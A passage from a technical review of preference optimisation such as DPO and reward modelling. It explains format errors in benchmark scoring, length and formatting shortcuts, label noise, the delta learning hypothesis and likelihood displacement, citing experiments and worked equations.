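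| Margin about 3 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 73.0% |
| Margin about 5 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 72.2% |
| End | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | 71.1% |

Many of the format errors were invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which look plausible but aren't among the five valid labels. They became less common late in training, which accounts for the partial recovery in accuracy, but wrong choices among the valid labels kept becoming more common. Even if every unparseable answer at the end had been correct, accuracy would have been about 74%, almost 20 points below the start. Format errors can therefore explain only about a third of the loss.

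Strict scoring alone would have made accuracy on the extraction task appear to collapse, although there was no lasting loss. When the margin was about 3, accuracy averaged over the eight runs was 0.616 under strict matching and 0.988 when equivalent forms were accepted. In the run that Yuan examined in detail, 69 of 72 apparent failures came from variants such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Yuan had noticed the problem in the pilot and chose the more lenient rule before the remaining runs.

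Yuan suggests that accuracy falls more on tasks whose format is further from the long prose answers in the preference data. Routing, which needs a single label, fits this idea, but three tasks are too few to establish it. There was also no run without the SFT term, so its effect on the drop in accuracy is unknown.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

The simplest measurement is the format-error rate, the share of responses in which the scorer can't find a valid answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) reports these failures separately from wrong answers, although both count against accuracy. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 97.6% of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and on none from the nine-billion-parameter version. The smaller model could therefore score at most 2.4%, even if all its unparsed answers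 were correct.

But a format error doesn't prove that the model had the right answer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes models that never reached the required closing line because they got stuck in endless calculations. Someone needs to read a sample of the failures to distinguish these cases from correct answers in the wrong format.

Accuracy among parseable answers excludes unreadable responses. If it falls, as it did in label routing, format alone can't explain the damage. But the parseable answers may be to easier questions, so it helps to calculate upper and lower limits on accuracy as well. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, by counting unreadable answers as all wrong, correct at the rate of chance, or all correct. For one model, about two-thirds of a 13.2-point gap between two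 groups of Indian languages depended on how unreadable answers were counted.

Option-probability accuracy shows whether the model still favours the right answer when it doesn't have to write one. Base Mistral, for example, kept its MMLU score after DPO on BeaverTails but did worse than the SFT version on AlpacaEval. Such contrasts are only suggestive, because the two benchmarks need different skills. Scoring the same items by option probability and by written answer, before and after training, would be more informative.

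Few-shot prompts put worked examples before the question to show the required answer format. If accuracy recovers, the model still had the ability. A failure to recover doesn't prove the ability is gone, because the examples may not have been enough to bring it out.

The strongest check for lost knowledge is to train the model briefly on the answer format and see whether its accuracy recovers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. It recovered to between 96% and nearly 100% when the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old data, so most of the knowledge had survived.

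The timing of the check matters too, because a single accuracy score can't distinguish facts that are temporarily hidden from facts that are lastingly damaged. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on facts about invented people and then on new facts alone. In one set-up, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on them, and then slowly declined. A shift common to all the old facts caused the collapse, hiding them but leaving the differences between them largely intact. The later decline came from changes to individual facts, which accumulated and did lasting damage.

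Training a model on the test format must not also teach it the missing facts, because that would hide a real loss of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a good example of how to avoid this. It filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. To test whether low scores reflected missing knowledge or an unfamiliar test format, it then trained the models on 98,764 documents in MMLU's question format, after applying the same filter to those documents.

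### What these tests show about base models

Changing the prompt alone can make a base model look incapable. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks without further training. The model averaged 38.2% when prompted with only the question, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant and included tags for reasoning and answer.

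The best template depends on the base model. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the conversational template, while Qwen2.5 models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined to their answers, which would make those models less like raw base models. Testing a base model with an unsuitable template makes its starting score too low, which may hide a real decline after preference optimisation.

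Another way to isolate the effect of format is to train for format alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B whenever a program could read its final answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper compared this with rewarding only correct answers and concluded that rewarding correctness could bring further improvement if the training example was well chosen.

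In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with the format requirement (strict accuracy) and without it (lenient accuracy). Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was already instruction-trained. The early gain from short reinforcement learning was mostly in format. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the required answer tags from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Reasoning improved later, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with 2,000 more steps.

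Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at first and right after reinforcement learning. The model could already solve all 29 before that training, since it answered each one correctly at least once when they sampled 64 responses per problem.

A broken answer format doesn't explain every low score. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested models on choosing the best move in a game. Even when forced to use the exact answer template, untrained models chose correctly only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% after reinforcement learning.

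All four studies concern reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and none trains a base model on preference pairs, but their methods would transfer easily to that setting. Counting unparseable responses would be a good start in explaining base Mistral's fall on BBH.

### Why format failures matter and how to repair them

A person can find the answer 42 in a chatty sentence, but software that expects a number in a fixed place may miss it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, with answers requested as JSON. The model wrapped every response in code-block markers, so none of the 1,319 responses was valid JSON, even where the mathematics was right. A developer who needs JSON would have to fix the formatting before using the output.

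Changing the prompt or checking each response after generation can reduce formatting errors without retraining. A rewritten prompt that forbade the extra marks raised Gemma's accuracy on a validation set from zero to about 80% when only correctly formatted answers counted. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO that increases formatting errors, adds a program that detects a missing answer and then either extracts the final number or generates a new response. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.8% to 65.3%.

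Preference optimisation can itself repair a broken format. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that SFT had left its eight-billion-parameter model with no reasoning text in 64.5% of its responses. DPO on pairs that differed mainly in the reasoning then restored the format and recovered part of the lost benchmark performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a narrower method that applies the DPO loss only to the parts of a response that concern format, so valid reasoning in a rejected response is not penalised.

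None of these repairs can restore a fact or skill that the model has truly lost. Restoring it requires training on data that contain it or returning to a checkpoint from before the loss.

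## What does a preference pair teach a model that cannot follow the prompt?

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both fall when a model separates the chosen response from the rejected one, whichever features it uses. Length, tone, markup or a refusal phrase can often predict which response was chosen without reference to the question. A model that doesn't understand requests can probably learn only from features of the responses themselves, while one that does can also learn from how well each response meets the request. This is an inference, because most experiments on such shortcuts used instruction-tuned models or reward models built on them.

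### How a rule about length fits the labels

As an illustration, take 100 invented preference pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one 70 times. Suppose a model ignores the prompts and gives the longer response a lead of $m$ in every pair. Its average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

When the lead $m$ is zero, the loss is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, which gives $m = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The rule therefore lowers the loss even though it is wrong on 30 pairs, and it works the same way on every prompt.

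In DPO, a policy can apply this rule by stopping less often. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the policy has a 2% chance of stopping after each token. If training cuts that chance to 0.5%, every token that continues a response becomes slightly more likely. The longer response has 300 more of these tokens, so its log-probability rises by about 4.6 more than the shorter one's. With a beta of 0.1, the reward margin grows by 0.46, although the policy has learned nothing about the content of either response.

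The model also gives longer answers to prompts outside the preference data, including multiple-choice questions that call for a single letter. A scorer that requires an exact match may reject those answers.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran an experiment that shows how far such a habit can go. They counted the bold section headings in responses from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which averaged 5.9. They then trained the model on responses that differed in their number of headings:

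| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, the number in the data. After DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model produced 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs rewarded more headings but set no upper limit. This model could already follow instructions, so that ability does not fully protect a model when the same single feature separates the responses in every pair.

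The contrast may help explain why base Mistral's BBH score collapsed after DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF but not after SFT. SFT would make refusals about as common as they are in the data, while DPO could make them much more common if they appeared more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Counting the refusals among the failed BBH answers would test this guess, which doesn't explain why the instruct version's score barely fell.

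### How common are these shortcuts?

The length shortcut is hard to remove because length partly reflects quality. People usually prefer detailed, comprehensive responses, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out, and these need more words. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, cite earlier studies which found that reward scores correlate strongly with text length and that outputs get longer after RLHF.

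Features other than length can also act as shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) extracts lexical diversity, sentiment and sycophancy from responses as well as length. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 40% or 50% of each response's tokens in three datasets, with little effect on their accuracy. Much of what distinguishes a chosen response therefore appears early, where tone, layout and refusals are already visible. But a good opening can also indicate a good answer, so this result doesn't prove that the reward models relied on shortcuts.

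However, there is evidence that reward models can use the prompt when given a feature that relates to it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added four measured features to a reward model and removed them in turn. Toxicity and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response contributed most, while length and refusals contributed modestly.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, supplied such a feature during training. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response, reasoning that this is easier when the response addresses the prompt. Adding the reconstruction error to a reward model's training raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The gain would have been smaller if the ordinary loss had already made full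 use of the prompt.

### Rewards that barely depend on the prompt

A more direct test is to change the prompt and check whether the reward model still scores the same response higher. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. They kept each pair of responses but replaced its prompt with others from the same dataset. On two datasets that had been part of the model's training, the gaps between the two scores stayed centred on their original values. The same response often scored higher even when neither response was written for the prompt.

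Mao and colleagues explain this with a decomposition of the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

$r_1$ depends on both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, while $r_2$ depends only on $y$. Most preference datasets contain each pair of responses only once, so the same two responses almost never appear under another prompt with the opposite label. Training can therefore lower the loss by widening the gap in $r_2$ between the two responses.

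Xu and colleagues removed the question from the input to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without this selection, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the reward model received only the solutions. These reward models learned from labels of correct and incorrect answers, so the results are only a partial guide to preference training.

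A mathematical solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, so a careful judge could also manage fairly well without seeing the question. The reward scores changed more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the question or paired solutions with the wrong questions than when they removed the question. So the reward models did use the question, at least to check that it was consistent with the solution.

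*Poolwise* (2026) found that the reward models it tested usually gave a response a higher score under its own prompt than under substitutes, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.97. This is compatible with Mao and colleagues' result, because a mismatched prompt can lower the scores of both responses in a pair by a similar amount, which leaves the gap between them about the same.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes none of the preference probabilities. The loss therefore does not directly train a reward model to judge how well a response matches its prompt. That ability probably comes largely from the underlying language model, which was trained on a great deal of text in which answers follow their questions. If so, a weaker base model would start preference training with less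 of this ability.

Even strong reward models often fail to adjust their preference to the request. *RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Three eight-billion-parameter models from the Skywork family had average accuracies of about 65% to 70%.

Requests also vary in wording, whereas a length rule applies under any wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested models on groups of ten related prompts and gave credit only when a model satisfied all ten. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 61.8% lower on this measure than on ordinary IFEval accuracy. Some fall is inevitable under such strict scoring, but GPT-5 fell by only 18.3%. A small model can apparently meet a request in one form without understanding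 it in general.

### What both responses have in common

In most public datasets, instruction-tuned models wrote both responses in a pair. Both usually address the question, keep to the conversation and stop when the answer is complete. A base model lacks these habits, but a pair gives little information about them because its two responses don't differ in whether they show them.

The decoder from Lu and colleagues provides some support. On 300 pairs from helpfulness, mathematics and safety datasets, the chosen response reflected the prompt better than the rejected one only about half the time. They conclude that their measure captures something separate from human preference. Another reading is that both responses were usually on topic, so the label depended on something else.

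The end-of-response token illustrates the problem. Suppose a base model gives this token a probability of 0.001 at the end of both responses. In SFT, the token alone adds $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$ to the loss, so training pushes its probability up strongly. If DPO raised the probability to 0.5 at the end of both responses, each response would gain 6.2 in log-probability, and the two gains would cancel in the reward margin. The DPO loss would not change, even though the model would now stop far more reliably.

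The same reasoning applies to the chat template. The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes before both responses, and a base model has to learn that an answer should follow it. Every SFT example teaches this by raising the probability of an answer after the marker, whereas DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of another. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, likewise write that a model has typically learned the correct input and output format by the end of SFT.

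These are deductions from the loss, and the cancellation is never perfect in a real network, because the two responses contain different words and their effects on shared habits can differ. DPO without SFT improved Llama 3.1 8B in the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, so some base models do learn something useful from pairs. But the heading experiment includes a measured case of cancellation. When both responses had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged, while SFT on three-heading responses lowered it.

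### When the rejected response is partly right

DPO assigns one label to a whole response. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the update for a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it fastest. The first term raises the probability of every token in the chosen response, and the second lowers that of every token in the rejected one. Words that open both responses cancel exactly. Once the responses diverge, the loss has no way to separate the good tokens in the rejected response from the bad ones.

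For example, a base model might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris. What is the capital of Germany?" A judge prefers "The capital of France is Paris." and rejects the first response because it adds a second question. The update then lowers the probability of that question, but also of beginning with "Paris", which was correct. If a benchmark accepts only the one-word answer, training on this pair makes the model less likely to give it.

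The fault is in the second half of the rejected response, so the pair can also teach something useful. But the model needs many such pairs to learn which part to avoid. A model that can already answer and then stop will rarely make this mistake, and its rejected responses are more likely to differ from the chosen ones in answer quality.

Geng and colleagues found a related problem with pairs in which both responses were good. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 over answers from the 32-billion version in one dataset and the 14-billion version in another. Training on either dataset lowered the model's average benchmark performance, although the chosen response was usually the better one. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. The researchers suspect that the model was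 learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Why training rarely reverses a wrong preference

One proposed reason for base models' poor results is that they make poor implicit reward models. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the missing measurements. It defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

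Even after preference training, four models of seven billion parameters, including Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set. Longer responses tend to have lower total probability, and chosen responses are usually longer, which partly explains why accuracy was below 50%. When the researchers divided the log-probability by the response's length, accuracy was still only 53% to 54%. With perfect training on perfect data, the same models could have reached well over 90% in most cases.

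The reference model explains much of the gap. Let $c$ be its preference for the wrong response, measured in log-probability:

$$c = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

To reverse the ranking, the policy has to gain at least $c$ on this pair, which means a reward margin of at least $\beta c$ or, equivalently, a loss no higher than $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.474 for $c = 5$, to 0.127 for $c = 20$, and to 0.007 for $c = 50$. Gaps of this size are ordinary for whole responses. If a chosen response has 20 extra tokens with a probability of 37% each, those tokens alone produce a gap of about 20.

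Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked individual preference pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially got wrong.

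A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the intended preference. Low ranking accuracy does not prove failure either, since DPO can improve a model without reversing many rankings. Ranking accuracy and the judged quality of the model's responses rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

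The reference models with low ranking accuracy included both base models, such as Mistral 7B, and models that had been through SFT, so the problem is not specific to base models. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the chosen responses, the models' ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. If SFT prepares a base model for DPO, it probably does so by some means other than correcting its rankings.

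### How noise weakens the signal

So far, we have assumed that the label correctly marks the better response. It can be wrong, especially when the two responses are similar in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, a quality gap of 0.2 means a judge picks the better response only $\sigma(0.2) = 55\%$ of the time.

Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors are random. The expected loss at a margin $m$ in favour of the better response is

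$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

At zero margin its slope is $-(1-2e)/2$, compared with $-1/2$ for perfect labels. Each wrong label cancels a correct one, so the expected signal is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 45% of labels wrong, as for a gap of 0.2, a tenth of the signal remains. The random variation from pair to pair doesn't shrink with it, so training would need roughly 100 times as many pairs to get an equally clear signal.

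By comparison, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, each had an error rate of about 16%, which leaves 68% of the signal.

Noise also gives shortcuts a greater advantage. A model that perfectly detects a quality gap of 0.2 can lower its loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. In the earlier illustration, the length rule lowered it to 0.611, a gain about 16 times as large. Random errors would weaken the length rule too, but a judge who leans towards longer answers repeats the same error, and the model can learn that error as if it were the preference.

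When a weak model writes both responses, they may often differ little in quality. If a base model answers the question in only 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, about 90% of random pairs contain two responses that don't answer it. A judge still has to choose one, perhaps for its grammar or length. Just under 10% of pairs contain one answer and one failure, and these can clearly teach the model to answer. That share rises to 50% for a model that answers half the time, as GPT-3 did with one question about code. A better starting model can therefore provide many more pairs that teach the missing skill.

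### DPO with unreliable supervision

Ye and colleagues tested what happens when the demonstrations and the preference labels both come from an unreliable source. In their main experiment, Gemma 2B supervised the training of the base version of Mistral 7B. One copy of Gemma wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, which the researchers used for SFT. Another copy judged which solution was better in pairs written by the fine-tuned Mistral model, and the researchers used these judgments as labels for several rounds of DPO.

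They compared this with their own method, iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to improve the SFT data. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half, and has each model write new solutions for the half it has not seen. The supervisor compares each new solution with the existing one. If it prefers the new solution, that solution can replace the old one, with at most 15% of the data replaced per round. SFT then starts again from the base model, using the revised data.

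The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. IPO, cDPO and rDPO are all variants of DPO, but cDPO and rDPO are designed to cope better with wrong labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

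Accuracy fell in every round of DPO, and none of the variants prevented a decline by the fourth round. Ye and colleagues also found little or no gain from DPO over SFT in three other settings, which used larger models and involved database queries and safe instruction-following.

Poor labels were a large part of the problem. DPO did improve on SFT when the researchers replaced Gemma's comparisons with ones that always favoured the better answer. The results above also depend on a filter that kept only the 15% of comparisons in which Gemma was most confident. Without it, accuracy after the first round was 32% instead of 36%.

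As expected, a larger beta made DPO less sensitive to bad labels. But the SFT model had learned mistakes from Gemma's solutions, and correcting them required large changes to the model, which the stronger regularisation also prevented. Iterative label refinement avoids this conflict because it starts again from the base model each time. A wrong comparison also does limited damage, since it only puts one worse solution into the dataset.

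Ye and colleagues argue that the labels contained systematic errors, such as failures of reasoning that recur across problems. This would explain why methods such as rDPO, which assume random errors, helped so little. The factor of $1-2e$ also assumes random errors, so it may understate the damage.

The result was milder when people supplied the labels. Workers had one to two minutes to write each response to an everyday instruction and at most a minute for each comparison. DPO improved the model, but the gains soon levelled off with a small beta and came slowly with a large one. Iterative label refinement improved the model more. Ye and colleagues suggest that people could still compare such responses fairly easily under time pressure.

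All these models went through SFT before DPO, so the study does not measure the effect of skipping SFT. It shows that unreliable pairs can cancel the benefit of DPO even for a model that has already learned the format. A base model would be trained on the same noisy pairs without having learned the format first.

### Weak responses with a reliable difference

Unreliable labels are a different problem from weak responses. Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from two poor responses if one is reliably better, even when both are worse than what the model could write itself. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" means the difference in quality between the two responses.

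In their main test, they had two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answer the same prompts. They always labelled the larger model's response as chosen, without looking at it, and used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. They also tried a pair of even smaller models. The last column gives the mean score on 11 benchmarks.

| Training, scores in per cent | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
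|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, no further training | 66.1 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B chosen over 0.5B | 67.4 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B chosen over 1.5B | 69.4 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 69.8 | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 pairs used responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o. The pairs built with the three-billion-parameter model matched their results, even though that model scored about the same as the student on average. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9% before training on a set of pairs from older, weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered that average to 56.1%, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9% to 64.5%.

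The labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgement in 80.5% of cases. If GPT-4o was always correct, the labels retained 61% of the signal. That seems to have been enough, because relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average of 62.9%. The size of the gap between the responses mattered more than the accuracy of the labels. Larger average gaps brought larger gains, up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale.

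Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student to the ideal classifier, where 1 means perfect agreement. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

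and the problem has enough dimensions. Here $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the gap between the teachers and not on how good either is. In a problem with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point the same way, so $s$ is usually small. If the teachers' difference reinforces a mistake that the student already makes, $s$ is large and training can make the student worse.

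This condition helps reconcile the two studies. Ye and colleagues had a weak judge compare responses from a single model, so the differences were often small and the judge's errors were systematic. Geng and colleagues used responses from two models of different ability, so they knew in advance which source was better. However, a language model is much more complex than a linear classifier, and every student in the language-model experiments could already follow instructions.

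A consistent difference between responses can also teach a model the wrong thing. The pairs with three and two headings were perfectly consistent, and they produced a model that put headings almost everywhere. In a useful set of pairs for a base model, the two responses would match in length and markup and differ mainly in whether they meet the request. Training the same base model on these pairs and on ordinary ones would show whether learning shortcuts limits its performance.

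## Why can training on a pair make the good answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability increases relative to the rejected one's, so the loss still falls if both probabilities drop and the rejected one's drops by a larger factor.

### What the loss rewards

For one pair, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability since the start of training:

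$$\Delta = \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The reward margin is $\beta\Delta$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the terms from the frozen reference model are constants, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

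Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight. This weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training changes one pair as follows, with log-probabilities in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
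| Chosen | −180 | −185 | −5 |
| Rejected | −150 | −175 | −25 |

Here $\Delta$ is 20 and the margin is 2.0, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. But the chosen response is about 148 ($e^5$) times less likely than before, and it is still less likely than the rejected one.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name, and their analysis shows when it happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step on this pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

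$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, which also makes similar text less likely. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 units and the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap between them grows by 2.6, although both responses become less likely.

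The loss is also a poor guide to how far the model has moved, because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$. A loss of 0.13 means a gap of 20 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 200 nats when $\beta$ is 0.01. But a lower $\beta$ doesn't always move the model further, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a fixed learning rate and several values of $\beta$ in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token with a $\beta$ of 0.01 and 0.83 with 0.002, but at the smallest values the model hardly moved.

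### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must gain the probability that these two lose. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores (logits) into token probabilities, helps explain which responses gain it.

Consider a single position and a training step that only pushes the rejected token down. With a step size of 1, each other token's logit rises by that token's current probability $p_i$, while the rejected token's logit changes by $p_l - 1$. The token that is already most probable therefore gets the largest lift. The effect depends on where the rejected token started:

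| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected token already unlikely** | | |
| Habitual continuation | 0.90 | 0.957 |
| Correct | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Other | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| **Rejected token fairly likely** | | |
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rejected | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Other | 0.25 | 0.29 |

When the rejected token had a probability of 0.01, lowering it freed almost no probability for the other tokens. The habitual token's probability still rose by 0.057, and more than half of that came from the correct token. When the rejected token had a probability of 0.35, the probabilities of both remaining tokens rose, and the correct token's rose more because it was already the more likely of the two.

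Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that lowering the probability of one option always raises the probability of the most likely of the others. The remaining options tend to lose probability if the distribution has a sharp peak, and more so if the rejected option was already unlikely. If the distribution is uniform, all the other options gain equally.

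Real DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the correct token in the first example is the chosen one and competes with the rejected token at the same position, the two pushes together raise its logit by 1, lower the rejected token's logit by 1 and leave the others unchanged. The correct token's probability then rises from 0.06 to about 0.15. In this simple picture, squeezing happens only where the two responses have already diverged. There, training pushes a rejected token down after words that the chosen response doesn't contain, so no chosen token is pushed up in the same context. Because all contexts share the model's parameters, the effect can still spread to the chosen response.

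Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. Each run used 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, answers to other questions and scrambled text.

Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of nearly everything they tracked eventually fell during DPO. They then looked up the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses (−130 to −90). The lost probability had therefore gone to tokens that were already the most probable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some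 models repeat phrases after preference training.

The effect should be strongest in off-policy training, where the responses come from another source and the policy may give them low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already scores poorly. The loss on such a pair is small, but training can still push the rejected response's probability down too strongly.

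If an unlikely rejected response causes the trouble, making it more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including both the chosen and rejected responses in SFT. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model to the usual SFT model in 47% of comparisons. After both models went through the same four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it in 69%. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. The other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts. The judges' preferences don't show whether benchmark accuracy improved.

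### Pairs whose responses are too similar

Squeezing cannot be the only cause, because displacement also occurs when both responses consist of one token and compete at the same position. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word responses. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

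| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability |
|---|---|---|
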